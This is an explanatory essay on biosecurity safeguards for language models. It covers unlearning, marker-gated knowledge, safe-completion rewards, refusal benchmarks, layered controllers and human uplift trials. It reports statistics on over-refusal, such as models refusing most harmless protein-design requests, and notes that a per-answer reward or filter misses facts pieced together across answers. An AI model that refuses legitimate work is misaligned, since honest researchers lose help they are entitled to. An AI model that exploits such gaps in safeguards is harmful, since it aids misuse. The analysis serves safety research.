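Removing knowledge after training is difficult because a model uses much of the same machinery to answer harmless and dangerous questions. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, records a model's internal activity on harmless questions that resemble the dangerous ones. The method finds the directions that account for 95% of this activity and allows changes only at right angles to them. In the layers it edits, those directions took up 8% of the dimensions on average, leaving the other 92% available for changes.

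On the small model Qwen3.5-4B, compliance with dangerous requests fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, while accuracy on the matched harmless questions stayed at 100%. On Gemma-3-4B, compliance fell only from 30.6% to 23.3%. The method can remove only what isn't needed to answer the harmless questions.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) describes a method that keeps dangerous knowledge in the model. During training, a marker precedes dangerous sentences, and the model learns to answer dangerous questions if the marker is present and refuse them otherwise. The company never adds the marker to a public user's request. In a model with 14 billion parameters, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, while the average score on general tests fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Training the model only to refuse cut the two scores to 1.9% and 47.9%.

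When the models had to write out their answers, the marked model still refused 30% of ordinary virology questions, a considerable burden on honest users. A competing method that erases knowledge refused none of them, but it answered most dangerous questions wrongly instead of refusing, and 13.8% of those wrong answers still contained usable details, compared with 6.9% for the marked model.

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, models that retained more of the dangerous knowledge refused more selectively (a rank correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs). This fits the theorem that an editor who sees both the dangerous and the useful fact does at least as well as one who sees only the useful fact. But retaining the dangerous knowledge keeps I(S;θ) high. Lee and colleagues assume that nobody outside the company has the model's weights, and anyone who stole them would also get that knowledge.

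### Giving less detail

OpenAI used to train its models to comply or refuse according to what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates a weakness of this approach with two requests for the same details of a circuit that ignites a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's model o3 answered the request phrased in technical language but refused the blunter one.

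Their replacement, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the answer. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, general guidance without operational details, and a refusal that suggests something else. In a second stage, it practises on further requests and receives a reward for each answer equal to

helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. A good alternative counts as help. Asked about the circuit, GPT-5 withheld the numbers, named the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for the manufacturer.

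The researchers compared models on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. When two models differed only in their safety training, the one trained with the new method gave safer answers to dual-use requests, and its safe answers were slightly more helpful. GPT-5 answered dual-use requests safely 9 percentage points more often than o3, though those two models differ in many other ways. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Human reviewers who didn't see OpenAI's policy also found the new method's answers more helpful. In the controlled comparison, they preferred its answers 53% of the time and the older method's 30%, and rated the rest as ties.

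This reward has no limit on leakage comparable to the privacy funnel's minimum for usefulness. An answer with helpfulness 1 and safety 0.6 earns 0.6, while a perfectly safe answer with helpfulness 0.5 earns less. The model can therefore learn to give a slightly unsafe answer when it is much more helpful. The reward is also calculated for one answer at a time, so it doesn't discourage two answers that are each safe but together reveal a dangerous fact. A licensed fireworks technician who needs the numbers gets the checklist instead.

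### Do models refuse the right questions?

A model can have a high refusal rate because it detects dangerous requests or because it refuses nearly everything. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases using 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions. The first version concerns an ordinary human protein, the second a protein from a dangerous organism, and the third a toxin or a protein from a strictly controlled pathogen. The main score, Youden's J, is the refusal rate for the third version minus the rate for the first. The table shows five of the 19 models tested in May 2026.

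| Model | Refused overall | Refused, human protein | Refused, toxin or controlled pathogen | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.00 |

Kimi has the highest refusal rate and refuses all versions at nearly the same rate. Grok ranks seventh by refusals and first by J. The newer Claude model refused more than twice as many harmless requests as the older one. It could not refuse more requests in the riskiest version, because the older model already refused all of them.

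Most of the users refused are honest, because honest users far outnumber misusers. Suppose one in 1,000 users of a protein-design service meant harm and everyone else asked about human proteins. At these refusal rates, Opus 4.7 would stop the misuser but also turn away about 765 honest users. Grok would turn away 30 honest users and have an 82% chance of stopping the misuser.

J is not a neutral measure either, because it penalizes a model for helping with the riskiest versions, which still describe legitimate research. When Weidener and colleagues replaced those versions with 15 requests openly aimed at harm, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 0.13 to 0.92. Counting refusals also misses partial help. Nine models refused fewer than half of the riskiest requests and answered at least a tenth of them with caveats and omissions.

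A selective model's refusals also leak information, as do those of any filter that withholds answers based on content. If the human and the riskiest versions of a request are equally likely, there is a 96% chance that a request Grok refuses is the riskiest version, compared with a 51% chance for one Kimi refuses. The leak is harmless here because the lists of controlled pathogens are public.

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, tested 52 models on 398 biology requests that they think a model should refuse from the general public and 144 that it should answer for anyone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the first group, the highest rate of any model, but answered only 76.3% of the second. Most of its mistakes were on harmless questions close to dangerous subjects. A model can refuse more of the first group without answering much less of the second. Within weeks, Gemini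 3.1 Pro's refusal rate for the first group rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its answer rate for the second changed by at most about two percentage points.

The most permissive model, DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 379 of the 398 requests that it should have refused. A misuser whom one company turns away can ask another company's model, so a strict refusal may make a model less useful to honest users while hardly slowing the misuser. Marshall and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct, so these figures do not show how many would work.

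The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that its model refused 64.6% of requests on the same benchmark, but cautions that this rate doesn't measure the harm of refusing legitimate requests. Beam refused 62.9% of requests related to catastrophic harm and 67.3% of those about legitimate but exploitable research. It therefore barely distinguishes between the two kinds, whereas Marshall and colleagues would open the second to verified scientists. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) attributes such errors to wording. A model may refuse a routine task because of an alarming keyword and miss a hazard hidden in a protein structure file.

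### What does an added safeguard contribute?

Many AI products have several safeguards in a row, and a refusal rate does not show which of them did the work. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, studied biology assistants in which a company's model may refuse a request, and a separate controller checks whatever the model drafts. The controller can approve the draft, add a warning, redact it or refuse. Let P be 1 if the model refuses and 0 otherwise, and let D be 1 if the controller intervenes on a draft. The user meets an intervention when

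P + (1 − P)D = 1.

The controller can't undo the model's refusals, so honest users face at least the model's own refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% of one set of legitimate questions, and no controller could bring that figure down to the study's limit of 20%.

Mahato measured four things separately: accuracy on ordinary biology tasks, the share of legitimate requests that trigger an intervention, the number of correct answers delivered to WMDP's hazardous questions, and selectivity. Selectivity is the intervention rate on risky requests minus the rate on matched harmless ones, calculated the same way as J. In this study, "uplift" means a change in these scores relative to a chosen starting point, which does not directly measure what a person could do.

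The main test, which had rules fixed in advance, paired each of two models with each of three controllers. A combination passed if it kept interventions on ordinary tasks below 20% and had positive selectivity, both with statistical confidence. Two of the six combinations passed, both with Claude Opus 4.5. One used a controller that looks for features of the text, such as numbered steps, and the other used a Gemini model as moderator. Mahato then ran both on 104 new pairs of requests. The table compares them with Opus alone.

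| Test | Safeguards | Interventions on harmless requests | Interventions on risky requests | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 pairs | Opus alone | 21 | 47 | 55.3 |
| 47 pairs | Opus and text features | 21 | 47 | 55.3 |
| 47 pairs | Opus and Gemini | 23 | 47 | 51.1 |
| 104 pairs | Opus alone | 31 | 92 | 58.7 |
| 104 pairs | Opus and text features | 31 | 95 | 61.5 |
| 104 pairs | Opus and Gemini | 42 | 92 | 48.1 |

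In the first test, Opus refused every risky request, so the controllers had no risky answers to block. The Gemini moderator approved every draft it judged, and its two extra interventions were malformed replies that the rules counted as interventions. In the second test, the Gemini moderator added 11 interventions on harmless requests and none on risky ones. Someone who saw only the final refusals would have credited both controllers with selectivity that came from Opus.

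Both combinations failed the second test because they intervened on too many harmless requests, 45% and 49% of those in the 47 pairs. They had passed the first test because its 20% limit applied to routine laboratory questions, and they intervened on 0% and 3.7% of those. The burden on legitimate users therefore depends heavily on which users are counted.

We can't tell what is left in an answer just from knowing that a controller redacted it. Mahato tried to measure this with language models as judges, and required them to recognise at least 90% of the time which direction an edit had changed an answer in. The best judge was right 59.4% of the time, so Mahato makes no claim about the content of the answers.

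A tested combination is on Mahato's utility–risk frontier if no other tested combination does at least as well on all four measures and better on at least one. The privacy funnel's frontier covers every possible rule, but calculating it requires the joint probabilities of the useful and dangerous facts. Mahato's requires only test results, but it leaves out any controller that wasn't tested. A much better filter might exist, and nobody can say how much better without those joint probabilities.

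### What people manage to do

Uplift studies with human participants come closer to measuring harm because they estimate the difference V_g(S|A) − V_g(S) directly, without counting bits. A control group that has only the internet shows what people can achieve without the model.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, some lasting up to 13 hours. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information.

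In a laboratory trial, however, models did not raise novices' completion rate. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models for eight weeks, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The core tasks followed the steps for producing a virus, in this case a harmless one. Of the novices with models, 5.2% completed these tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

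The trial had only nine successes in total, so the true success rate with models could be anywhere from a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate. Participants with models tended to get further through the steps, and models have improved a lot since mid-2025. Still, the contrast between the two studies is a reason not to treat correct answers as a measure of harm.

### A cake with a secret ingredient

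A harmless example shows which of a company's choices the theorems can inform. A bakery's chatbot answers questions about a cake with one secret ingredient, S. A rival baker thinks S is one of 16 equally likely ingredients, four of which are nuts. A customer with a nut allergy asks whether the cake contains nuts. Let W be the true answer.

The ingredient determines whether the cake contains nuts, so H(W|S) = 0. The ceiling on usefulness therefore implies that every useful bit leaks at least one bit about the ingredient, however the answer is worded. A truthful answer gives the customer h(¼), or about 0.81 bits, and tells the rival the same amount about the ingredient. The rival's chance of guessing the ingredient on the first try rises from 1 in 16 to an average of 1 in 8. Random answers would protect the recipe better, but a false "no nuts" could put the customer in hospital.

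But she may not need W. If she only wants a cake she can eat, the chatbot can recommend a nut-free sponge to everyone who asks, whether or not the secret cake contains nuts, and this leaks nothing. The ceiling applies once somebody has decided what the useful fact is, and that decision doesn't follow from any theorem.

If the rival can use the chatbot too, the secrecy capacity is zero, and the bakery would have to give the customer something the rival lacks. For example, it could answer only people with a doctor's note, in private. The theorems on keys show why some such advantage is necessary. They don't establish whether a customer will repeat the answer to the rival, or whether it is reasonable to demand a note from someone buying a birthday cake for a friend's child.

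A bakery that answers customers' allergy questions but wants to keep an ingredient secret from a rival also has to decide how many questions to allow. Four yes-or-no questions that each halve the list are enough to identify one ingredient among 16, because by the chain rule the total leakage is the sum of what each answer reveals given the earlier ones. If each person may ask only one question, nobody learns more than one bit alone. But the rival can bring three friends and combine their answers, and a customer with two allergies can ask about only one of them.

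The risk of answering also depends on what people already know. If the label already reads "contains nuts", repeating it reveals nothing new, and a refusal would only inconvenience the customer. But if the rival has heard from a supplier that the bakery buys no nuts except hazelnuts, a "yes" would give him the ingredient. Dwork and Naor proved that such side information can exist for almost any useful answer, though the bakery can only guess whether this rival has it.

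Most people would tell the customer the truth and accept the risk to the recipe, because her health matters more. A gain function can record that preference, but somebody has to state it first. *BioSecBench-Refusal* makes the same point about biology, where the acceptable level of dual-use risk is "not fixed by nature" and depends on human values.

### Are the bounds any use without the probabilities?

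A critic would say that the cake example works only because it comes with numbers. There are no such numbers for dangerous knowledge, and a company can't set a filter's threshold using a bound it can't calculate. The developers described here didn't use such a bound.

The objection is sound for the privacy funnel, H(W|S) and any budget in bits that depends on what readers believe, but it is much weaker for results that hold whatever the probabilities are.

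Defenders of the theory value these results because they show which promises a company can't keep. A company can't promise that its public chatbot will explain a procedure to doctors while keeping it from equally well-informed poisoners. If it only checks each answer separately, it also can't promise that a persistent user will never piece together a dangerous method. It can promise to remove specified documents from the training data or to restrict a subject to verified users, and an auditor with access to its records can check whether it did.
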